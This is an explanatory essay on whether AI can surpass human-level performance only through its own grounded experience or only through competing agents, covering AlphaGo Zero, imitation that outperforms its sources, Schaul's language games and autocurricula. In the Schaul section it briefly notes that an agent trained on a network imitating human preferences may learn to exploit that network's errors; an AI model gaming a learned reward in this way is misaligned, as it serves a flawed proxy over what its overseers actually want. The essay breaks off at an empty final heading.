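# Does going beyond human data require competing agents, or only grounded experience?

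## What is the human-data ceiling, and which two conclusions are drawn from it?

The human-data ceiling is a limit that some AI researchers expect any system to reach if it learns only from people, either by copying human examples or by aiming at the approval of human judges. They think such a system can become about as good as the best people at a task, but then stops improving. Researchers who accept this limit have drawn two conclusions from it. The milder one is that AI can go well beyond people only by learning from its own experience, which means acting and observing what happens. The bolder one is that this experience must include competition with other systems that are also learning.

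Much of the early evidence came from programs that play board games. The best-known case, a pair of Go-playing programs, fits both conclusions equally well, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Learning from people

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it text that a person wrote, and the network gives a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word the person actually used. After trillions of these adjustments, the network can write fluent text. It has also learned a good deal about the world, because some knowledge of chemistry helps in predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook.

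The simplest argument for a ceiling is that the network is scored at this stage on how well it matches what humans wrote. Where the human author made a mistake, a network that predicts the mistake scores better than one that predicts the correction.

To turn a network that continues text well into a useful assistant, developers add a training stage that uses human ratings. People pick the best of several answers to the same question, or mark a single answer as good or bad, and developers adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Since people are too slow to rate millions of answers, developers usually train another network to predict the ratings and use its predictions instead. The model can now produce answers that nobody ever wrote down. But raters usually judge an answer by reading it, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement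 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). If the raters don't see the merit of an unusual strategy, the model is not rewarded for finding it. Developers now add other kinds of training, but the argument about the ceiling starts from these two stages.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainer sets (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Go illustrates these terms. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other.

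The learning program is the agent. Its environment is everything that responds to its actions, which in Go means the board, the rules and the opponent. Its policy is its way of choosing actions. In a Go program, the policy can be a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move. The reward in DeepMind's first Go program was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the end of the game. Training makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Nobody labels individual moves as good or bad. Bad moves sometimes appear in won games, but over many thousands of games good moves appear in wins more often, so the policy drifts towards them.

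Human ratings can also serve as a reward, so the stage of language model training that uses them is usually reinforcement learning too. But that reward comes from raters' opinions, which can be wrong about what works, whereas the reward in Go comes from the final board position, which determines who won.

A program learning Go also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against a current or older copy of itself. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that self-play is attractive because the opponent is always of a suitable strength, and because an agent that learns to exploit its own errors has a reason to correct them in the next round. The opponent's strength matters because a beginner who played only champions would lose every game and couldn't tell better moves from worse ones.

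### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, first learned by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human player's move correctly 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy of this network through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.

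For matches, AlphaGo also used lookahead search, trying out many possible continuations before choosing a move. Oddly, the imitation network supplied better candidate moves for this search. The AlphaGo paper suggests this is probably because people choose among a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

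In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in the opening paragraph of *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. Their program started with random weights and was given little beyond the rules. At each position, it used its current network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found much stronger moves than the network alone. The program played a move chosen by the search and continued until the game ended and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its forecast of the winner closer to the actual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

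AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the method's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

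The score of 100 to nil is weaker evidence for that explanation than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes in the design were each worth around 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. For a fairer comparison, they also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games.

On a set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player played better Go, beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of those professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

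This is one of the clearest illustrations of the ceiling, but the human games in the comparison came from amateurs. The result therefore shows that a network trained to imitate amateurs fell well short of what self-play could reach, not that the ceiling is at the level of the best human players. A network trained only on champions' games might have done better, if enough of those games existed.

### Two changes at once

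The human-trained network learned from data produced by people, while the self-taught one learned from its own games. Only the self-taught network had an opponent, and this opponent improved at exactly the same pace as the learner. We would expect the same result whether the human-trained network lacked experience or a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered.

The self-play data also differed because its moves came from a lookahead search, so the network learned from better moves than it would have chosen without one. The search may explain some of the success.

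The first AlphaGo already used self-play, so comparing it with AlphaGo Zero does not show the effect of adding an opponent. AlphaGo Master is more informative. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data, and it still played far better than human professionals. Evidently, starting from human data does not limit a program to human level if it can go on to learn from its own games. It is harder to say whether the human start explains Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, because Master also used handmade descriptions of the board and fast simulated playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did without. If there is a ceiling, it applies to systems that learn only from people.

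Studying a learner with plenty of experience and no rival would separate the two explanations, but Go is poorly suited to this test. Leibo and colleagues imagine the game without the white stones, where a lone player has only to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with black stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. A researcher could instead train the learner against a fixed program, which would count as single-agent reinforcement learning because the environment would contain no other learner. Silver and colleagues did not report such a run for AlphaGo Zero.

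### The experience claim and the competition claim

The experience claim is that superhuman AI must learn largely from its own interaction with an environment. The competition claim is that this experience must come at least partly from competing with other learning agents.

Silver and Sutton are the best-known defenders of the experience claim, and investors have backed it. Kahn reports that Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. No one has stated the competition claim as plainly. Leibo and colleagues come close when they argue that a lone learner's environment limits how clever it can become, and that other learners can keep raising that limit. But they give cooperation as large a role as competition, so the competition claim is narrower than their argument.

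Competing with another agent is one way of interacting with an environment, because the rival is part of what responds to the learner's actions. The competition claim therefore implies the experience claim, but not the reverse. A program that writes code, runs it, and learns from which tests pass has plenty of experience but no opponent. Some training set-ups, such as one model writing problems for another, are hard to classify.

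If a system became superhuman on human data alone, that would count against both the experience claim and the competition claim. If it became superhuman by trial and error without a rival, that would count against only the competition claim. Another success for self-play, however impressive, provides little evidence about the competition claim unless somebody has tried the same task without an opponent.

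AlphaGo Zero was superhuman, but only at one game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and it excludes AlphaGo by name. Either conclusion about the human-data ceiling could be true in some domains and false in others, so extending a result from Go to medicine or law requires a separate argument.

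### What "requires" can mean

To say that superhuman AI requires experience, or requires competition, can mean at least three things.

"Necessary" can mean that the alternative is logically impossible. Almost nothing about training is necessary in this sense. AlphaGo Zero's network is a long list of numbers, and someone could in principle generate the same list by rolling dice. That is extremely unlikely but not contradictory, so self-play is not logically necessary even for superhuman Go.

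It can mean that the alternative will not reach the goal in practice, with the data, computing power and time that people can realistically get. Silver and Sutton make this kind of claim when they write that imitation by itself "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. Such a claim is a prediction that one working system can refute, and it can go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

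It can also mean only that the alternative is less efficient. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake a program that had trained for months. This is evidence about efficiency, but it doesn't show whether a slower method using human data would eventually have reached the same level.

The AlphaGo Zero experiment established something weaker than any of these claims. Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is "fully feasible" in the hardest domains, and their program proves it for Go. This shows that human games are unnecessary, but not that self-play is necessary, and much loose talk about AlphaGo confuses the two. Genewein and colleagues are more careful. They think that training on self-generated interaction data may overcome a shortage of good human data, and they list large collectives of agents as one of four possible pathways to superintelligence, alongside scaling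 up existing methods, new paradigms, and AI that improves AI.

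## What must be true for superhuman AI to need its own grounded experience?

The best-known argument for the experience claim is the essay by Silver and Sutton. David Silver led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning as a field. They report no new experiments, and they spend most of their pages on what future agents might do. Their reasons for thinking that we need such agents come down to four premises:

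1. In key domains such as mathematics, coding and science, a system that only imitates people does not get beyond the people it imitates.
2. A reward based on human prejudgement cannot credit a strategy that the raters underrate.
3. To keep improving, a system needs data that get better as it does, and any static procedure for generating data will soon fall behind.
4. An agent's environment supplies grounded signals, and learning from them provides data of the kind the system needs.

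Silver and Sutton conclude that superhuman agents will learn "predominantly from experience", which still allows them to start from human data. Their lead example, the theorem prover AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs.

The argument works by elimination. If copying people, pleasing people and running a fixed data generator all eventually stop working, only the agent's own experience remains. The conclusion follows only if each premise holds and the list leaves out no other source of improvement.

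### No opponent in the premises

None of the four premises involves an opponent, and the agents Silver and Sutton imagine don't have one. A health assistant learns from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. A language tutor learns from exam results, and a scientific agent looking for a stronger material learns from measurements of tensile strength.

The word "self-play" appears once in the body of the essay, in a sentence about what reinforcement learning had already achieved. The sentence lists board games such as backgammon, Go and chess, but also Atari video games, a robot hand handling a Rubik's cube, and the cooling of data centres. Cooling a data centre involves no opponent, so competition can't be what all these successes have in common.

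Silver and Sutton don't exclude rivals either. Their list of possible grounded signals includes profit and sales, and a company's profit depends on what its competitors do, so an agent that learned to run a shop would soon have to compete with other shops. But they list profit alongside hunger and energy consumption, and don't suggest that agents learn more from signals that depend on competitors.

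People can be part of the environment too. If a user reports that a cake was tasty, that exercise left them tired or that a headache still hurts, Silver and Sutton count the report as a grounded reward. An expert who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be good is making a prejudgement, because nobody has yet experienced the result. In a footnote, they compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though humans are part of that experience. A superhuman system could therefore rely on such reports every day and still be consistent with the claim that it needs its own grounded experience.

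### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

Silver and Sutton give two reasons for thinking that imitating humans can improve AI only so far. First, they write that most of the data good enough to improve a strong agent has already been used for training or soon will be. They call the resulting slowdown demonstrable but don't show that it is happening.

Silver and Sutton's other reason is that human data can't contain what no human knows. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by running experiments and observing the results, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI will need to do the same.

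A discovery can sit unnoticed in data that people already have, so the learner doesn't always have to make the observations itself. Johannes Kepler needed observations of the planets to find that they move in ellipses, but he relied largely on those that Tycho Brahe had recorded. A network trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's tables would also gain from finding the ellipse, even though Brahe never found it.

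*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also gives direct evidence that an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Its networks learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess, without being given the rules or shown a board. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. When the networks almost always chose their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of roughly 1500, well above any player in their training data.

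The explanation starts with a proof that the ceiling is real for a perfectly faithful imitator. Suppose that k players produced the games, that each was equally likely to have produced any given position, and that player i earns an average reward of Rᵢ. The imitator plays each move as often as the group did, so its own average reward is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

and an average can't be larger than its largest member. The best player in the group does at least as well as the imitator.

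Zhang and colleagues got past this limit by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most probable choice. For example, in a position with one good move, each player might find it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise play one of ten bad moves, each 6 per cent of the time. A faithful imitator would also find the good move 40 per cent of the time. An imitator at a very low temperature would find it almost every time, because the good move is more common than any single mistake and would win a vote among the players.

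Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if the network was mainly avoiding an occasional disastrous move.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature imitator will fall into it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves in its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. If so, the method works less well as the players it imitates get better, which makes it less promising as a way to surpass world champions. Zhang and colleagues also write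 that the effect is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

A model can also beat its sources by combining what each of them knows, as well as by averaging out their errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on text from simulated experts, who each knew some facts about fictional people and places and were wrong about others. With 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

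Shared errors don't cancel in this way, but a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. In their simulation, the model was nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts who kept closely to their own subjects, even though each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts.

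A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each answer combined a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model got 34 per cent right, while a shortcut based on simple associations would have got 20 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its score rose above 60 per cent.

So the premise about imitation is false if it means that an imitator can never outperform the people in its data. The limit seems to lie closer to what people have collectively written down, plus whatever follows from combining it. That limit is high, because much of science consists of connecting results that different people already had. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills, and Silver and Sutton were chiefly concerned with new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs. A system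 that is superintelligent in Google DeepMind's sense must also outperform large groups of experts, not just each expert individually.

### What raters can recognise

The premise about prejudgement holds up better, although the limit it implies is higher than it sounds, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. A reader can follow a proof she could never have found and reward the system that found it. A system trained on such judgements can surpass its raters, up to the point where they can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

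Once an AI surpasses human experts, training it on their opinions can do harm. In DeepMind's comparison of two Go networks, the stronger player matched professionals' moves less often, so judges who graded moves by how professional they looked would have rewarded the weaker one. Silver and Sutton propose judging moves by the result of the game instead.

This answer changes little for tasks whose goal is to affect a reader. If someone laughs at a joke, the laugh is both a consequence of the joke and a human rating of it. Medical advice is different, since a patient can find it reassuring and still get worse. The premise matters most when the judgement comes long before the outcome, or when the judge never learns the outcome.

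### Could an agent learn without the outside world?

Silver and Sutton expect plenty of grounded signals once agents can act in the world. Such signals probably exist, but an agent can learn only from those that are frequent and clear enough. For example, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. Any one agent's proposals would change those levels only slightly, and over years. A materials simulator gives results much sooner, but the agent would also learn the simulator's errors.

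Choosing the signal is a further problem, and it helps explain why the field turned to human data. Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents mastered simulated tasks with one precise reward but did not progress to open-ended problems whose rewards are hard to define. They propose that a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the combination. A small amount of human data would then direct a large amount of independent learning, but they give no results for this proposal.

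An argument by elimination also has to rule out an option that Silver and Sutton don't list, a system that improves without any contact with the outside world. A few months before their essay, Schaul (2024) defended this possibility in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. He imagines an agent in a closed system and an outside observer who judges the agent's performance but can't communicate that judgment to the system.

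Schaul argues that such an agent can master any skill if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and match what the observer cares about. Its data must be broad enough, because even perfect feedback doesn't help an agent that never tries anything good. It must also have enough memory and computing power, which Schaul treats as a practical matter and sets aside.

Schaul gives the hypothetical example of a mathematical agent that works only with a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. It earns one point for each new proof that the checker accepts. It can also invent smaller results, called lemmas, and store them for later use. Over time it might learn to break hard theorems into reusable pieces and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when Schaul wrote.

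Schaul's mathematician never interacts with the physical world, but it is consistent with the claim that superhuman AI needs its own grounded experience. The proof checker is part of the agent's environment, and the agent gets a grounded reward by submitting proofs and finding out whether they work. If the example is sound, superhuman AI could in some fields get the experience it needs from a small artificial environment, without sensors or laboratories.

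The more radical case, which gives the paper its title, is an agent that improves through ordinary language alone. Schaul compares it to a circle of philosophers who talk for thousands of years without observing the outside world. If such an agent could improve without grounded rewards, Silver and Sutton's argument by elimination would fail, because they expect an ungrounded agent to become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

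Schaul thinks a closed system could in principle improve beyond its training data, but he finds that no current way of training language models provides adequate feedback for this. Predicting the next word can't take a model beyond its training data. Human preferences reflect what people want, but collecting them requires input from outside the system. Developers can train a network to imitate those preferences and keep it inside the system, but the agent may then learn to exploit the network's errors.

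Schaul proposes that agents play many small "language games", each with rules written in code and a score at the end. It is easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game than for thinking in general. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing, and it can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while. That is easier than grading every sentence, but the meta-critic still has to be right about what the observer wants. Until someone builds one that works, Schaul's argument is much stronger against the claim that AI must learn from the physical world than against the claim that it needs grounded reward.

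### Static data, where the case for competition attaches

Schaul's condition about coverage is close to Silver and Sutton's premise about static data, and the argument for competition starts from that premise. The premise is easy to accept. A program that generates addition problems with up to four digits can produce as many as anyone wants, but a model that has mastered them learns nothing from a million more.

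Experience avoids this problem because the agent helps produce its own data. A materials agent that has found a stronger alloy can experiment with variations on that alloy, which it could not have done before. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that a weaker agent never would, and it can learn from them.

But learning also depends on the environment. However good the agent is, it will run out of things to learn if its environment is too simple. A learner can outgrow a fixed environment just as it can outgrow a fixed data generator. The lone Go player who has lined the edge of the board with stones, for example, has plenty of experience and a perfectly grounded reward, but nothing left to learn.

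Silver and Sutton seem to assume that the real world won't run out of things for an agent to learn, though they say little about it. Sutton has since defended this view as the "big world hypothesis". A defender of competition can instead argue that when an agent's main difficulty is another learner, nobody has to keep enlarging the environment, because the opponent gets harder to beat as it learns, as AlphaGo Zero's did.

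Schaul makes a limited version of this point. He expects interaction among several agents to produce a rich variety of strategies, which he thinks is likely to meet at least part of the coverage condition. But his philosophers converse at least as much as they compete.

Competition is therefore one way to get data that improve as the learner does. To argue that competition is necessary, its defenders would have to show that no environment, however large, and no method of setting new tasks can keep challenging a strong learner unless another learner is competing with it. Silver and Sutton's premises don't support that claim.

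### Where Silver and Sutton now look for experience

Both men have founded companies to pursue learning from experience, but they may want that experience to come from different sources. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder, he has said he wants to build a system that learns endlessly.

His investors give more detail. Sequoia Capital's company profile, *Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* adds that the agent will learn without imitation or pre-training (an initial stage of learning from human text), in "a world built to teach it".

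This description comes from investors in the company, who have reason to make the project sound bold. If it is accurate, Silver now makes a stronger claim than he did in 2025, when he and Sutton still gave human data a role. The built world they describe could also have the same problem as static data, because engineers can build only so much, and a capable learner might exhaust it unless something in that world keeps changing.

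Other learners could do that job, and Silver's company has people who know how to use them. Kahn reports that Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied agents that learn to cooperate or compete and worked on agents that played capture-the-flag in teams in a video game, leads its science team. Huang and Lin credit self-play with the breakthrough in Go. But we can't infer from a hire and an investor's account of past successes whether Silver thinks rivals are necessary.

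Sutton founded his company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual. "We always act and we learn," he says. According to the episode's summary, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and consider the world far more complex than any simulator. They want agents that keep updating what they have learned as they encounter more of the world.

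This is hard to reconcile with training an agent from scratch in an engineered world. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since an agent's own actions in a simulator are not quite the same as a synthetic data set. But Sutton's remarks suggest that new lessons come from the complexity of the world itself, and Sequoia doesn't describe a competing learner as a requirement in either its descriptions of Ineffable or its summary of the interview.

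## What more must be true for superhuman AI to need competing agents?

People who think AI needs competing agents agree with Silver and Sutton that a learner needs experience, but they expect a lone learner's experience to stop teaching it anything new. Leibo and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. On this view, a learner alone in its environment can become only as clever as the environment requires, so somebody has to keep building harder environments for it to improve further.

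### The same board with one player and with two

Their example is Go without the white stones, where a lone player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. A learner might start by placing stones at random. By trial and error, it finds that larger enclosures score more, and eventually it lines the whole edge. Those stones take up 72 of the board's 361 points and enclose the other 289, and the learner gains nothing from more practice after that.

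If a second player places a white stone after each black one, Black can no longer take the whole edge, because White's stones get in the way and White is claiming territory too. The value of a move now depends on White's reply. If Black learns a way to enclose a corner, White can learn to invade it, and then Black needs a better method. The board is the same and the aim has hardly changed, but the game is now Go, which people have played and studied for thousands of years.

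Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. An autocurriculum makes exploration easier. A lone learner has to decide how often to try something new instead of the best thing it knows, and most experiments reduce its reward. A learner with a rival can keep choosing whatever seems best, because the rival will eventually make that choice fail and force the learner into new situations.

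This does seem to happen in Go. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts play, and later dropped some of them for new variations. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, stopped playing some openings it had favoured earlier.

If an AI has no rivals, researchers have to supply new challenges for it. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem" and compare the work to designing video games. They think life on Earth avoided it because each species is part of other species' environment. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which changed the conditions for everything that evolved afterwards.

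### Sutskever's emails of 2017

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already made a bolder case in private. In June 2017 he sent Elon Musk an update with the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces his emails, which became public through the court case between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

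Sutskever wrote that agents in a shared environment always face "the exact level of challenge", however smart they are, because they can succeed only by outsmarting one another. He expected superintelligences with similar abilities to challenge one another, as children do. He therefore thought agents would have to become more and more intelligent, "without bound", to win at self-play. A month later, he predicted that researchers would find the missing algorithm for AGI by experimenting for a few years in a "competitive multiagent simulation".

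An equal opponent guarantees a contest that is neither hopeless nor trivial, but not that there is always more to learn. Two equally matched players of noughts and crosses soon learn to draw every game, and then they can't improve any further, like the lone player who has lined the edge of the Go board. Players can keep improving at Go for so long because of its rules as well as their opponents.

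Equal opponents can also leave gaps in each other's training. A bot that practises against itself meets only the strategies it happens to try, which may not include the ones that would beat it. In July 2017, Sutskever reported that OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 had beaten one of the best players in North America, but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". A week later, he wrote that this no longer worked.

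### From a useful rival to a necessary one

A rival can clearly be a good source of challenges when the game is deep enough. For the competition claim to follow, four more things must be true:

- A strong learner eventually exhausts any fixed environment.
- Designers can't keep supplying new environments.
- Only competing learners can generate new challenges without limit.
- The skills that learners gain from these challenges are useful outside the contest.

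A lone learner could keep improving if one environment could challenge it indefinitely, if designers could create new environments as fast as it mastered them, or if something other than a rival could produce new challenges. If the skills learned through competition don't transfer to other tasks, competition will only make agents better at competing.

### Fixed rules can leave an unlimited amount to learn

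The lone Go player runs out of things to learn because its game is easy. Other one-player problems have no known limit to their difficulty. A program that proves theorems works in a fixed environment, since the rules of logic never change, but there is no hardest theorem. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. So a theorem prover can never finish the subject, and it doesn't need an opponent to make the subject hard.

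This shows that a learner won't necessarily exhaust a fixed environment, because an environment can have fixed rules and still never run out of new situations.

Sutton and Javed believe that the real world is like this too. Sutton explains their big-world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he says the world is "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent". An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and an approximation that works in one part of it will fail in another, so the agent has to keep learning wherever it goes.

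Sutton thinks the hypothesis is obviously true "because the world contains many other agents". This gives some support to the case for competition, since no mind can hold a complete copy of a world that contains other minds as complicated as itself. Other learners are therefore one reason an agent always has more to learn. But they don't have to compete with the agent or train alongside it, and could simply be people going about their own business. Sutton also mentions friction and wear in a robot's motors, which are hard to predict even though no other mind is involved.

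Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. They represent an agent as a program running inside a larger computation that is its world. One such world is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change colour according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule never changes, but the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can. An agent in this world takes up a finite part of the grid, so the world stays bigger than the agent however much the agent grows.

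Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores well if its behaviour becomes more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower its prediction error is than that of an agent that has stopped learning. Any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. The agent needs no rival, because changing its own behaviour changes what it has to predict.

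The result is weaker than it may sound, because the goal itself rewards continued learning. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as surrounding territory, might lose nothing if it stopped learning. The experimental results were also mixed. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes today's language models, had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler, sustained more as they grew.

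*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building artificial worlds in which even the best possible agent of any finite size would never stop learning. It includes a small example world that can perform any computation and in which the agent's only task is prediction. If such worlds work as intended, a lone learner could always have more to learn, even in a simulation.

Besides an endless supply of new data, a learner needs to be able to make progress. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out two ways that lone agents can get stuck. In small, unchanging worlds, they end up repeating the same actions and stop producing new data. In large worlds, the most valuable behaviour may be so complicated that an agent would almost never find it by chance, and so never gets the reward it needs to learn from. A rival of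 similar ability avoids this problem because the agent can do better against it by improving only a little.

There is some experimental evidence for this advantage. Leibo and colleagues describe a method that lets successful groups of agents grow in number, which increases competition for limited resources. This competition led agents to abandon mediocre behaviors that the best single-agent methods of the time did not escape.

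The best argument for competition is therefore about the order of challenges. A lone theorem prover will never run out of theorems, but something has to choose the ones just beyond its current ability.

### Who builds the next environment?

When Leibo and colleagues described the problem problem, researchers were building training environments largely by hand. AI companies have since put far more effort into this work. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pre-training, or more. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, from what he had heard, all the companies had teams that just produced new environments.

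AI can also do some of this work. Genewein and colleagues expect coding assistants to help build simulators, which can then produce more data as computing power grows. They list self-play as one remedy for a shortage of training data, alongside synthetic data, simulations and reinforcement learning in general. Two of Genewein's co-authors, Leibo and Graepel, also helped write the 2019 argument for autocurricula.

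Producing many environments is easier than producing the right ones. Sutskever suspects that developers get their ideas for new environments from the tests they want a model to do well on. This would help explain why models score well on tests but still make basic mistakes in ordinary use.

Javed's deeper objection to relying on designers is that human experts must work out what a suitable simulation should contain before engineers can build it, as they would for a drone that finds its way by echolocation like a bat. People would no longer have to supply the answers, but a form of the human-data ceiling would remain, because an AI could practise only what people had thought of and understood well enough to simulate.

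Javed's solution is for the agent to learn from the real world and build its own simulators, correcting them when they turn out to be wrong. Another solution is for a second model to design the tasks. If that model also learns, there are two learners, but they compete only if the designer gains when the other model fails.

So human designers working by hand probably can't keep up. That is a reason to automate their work, but a competing agent is only one way to do it.

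### Rivals can run out of challenges too

Competition between learners doesn't guarantee endless novelty. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect self-play to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also acknowledge that play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with players repeatedly learning and forgetting the same strategies. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the "problem problem".

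They think memory can break the cycle. Humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, so new discoveries can build on old ones instead of replacing them. Successful self-play programs do something similar by practising against many varied earlier versions of themselves.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who include Leibo, are more pessimistic about pure rivalry. They discuss two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Go, the most famous success of self-play, is one such game. As players of these games improve, the range of good strategies shrinks to a small set that beat one another in a circle, and the players' experience stops changing. The paper concludes that discoveries can keep building on one another only outside such games.

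*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) is more optimistic. It repeats the argument that a lone agent stops learning once it has mastered its task, and it describes autocurricula as unbounded "in theory", though still limited by the agents' capacity to learn and the range of strategies in the environment. The environment also limits a lone learner. In Go, a rival can make much more of the same board worth exploring, but if an environment is fixed, even rivals may eventually finish exploring it.

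Leibo and colleagues argue that learners can also challenge one another by cooperating. Suppose several villages fish in the same lake. Each gains by catching more, but if they all do so, the fish will disappear. The villages can agree on limits, but then someone has to look out for cheats, and each village would rather leave that job to the others. If they hire watchmen, someone has to check on the watchmen. Each solution creates a new problem, so learning to cooperate can produce an autocurriculum too.

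The villages in this example are rivals to some extent, because each can gain by cheating its neighbours. But they aren't trying to defeat one another, and they have to learn how to keep an agreement. If this counts as competition, the claim that superhuman AI needs competing agents becomes easier to defend but much less informative.

Recent authors tend to give both competition and cooperation a role. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents that compete and cooperate as a natural source of new tasks, and suggests that they "could be crucial" for true self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues write mostly about coordination and the division of labour when they discuss how groups of agents might become superintelligent. Neither work says that an AI must have opponents.

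### What open-endedness requires

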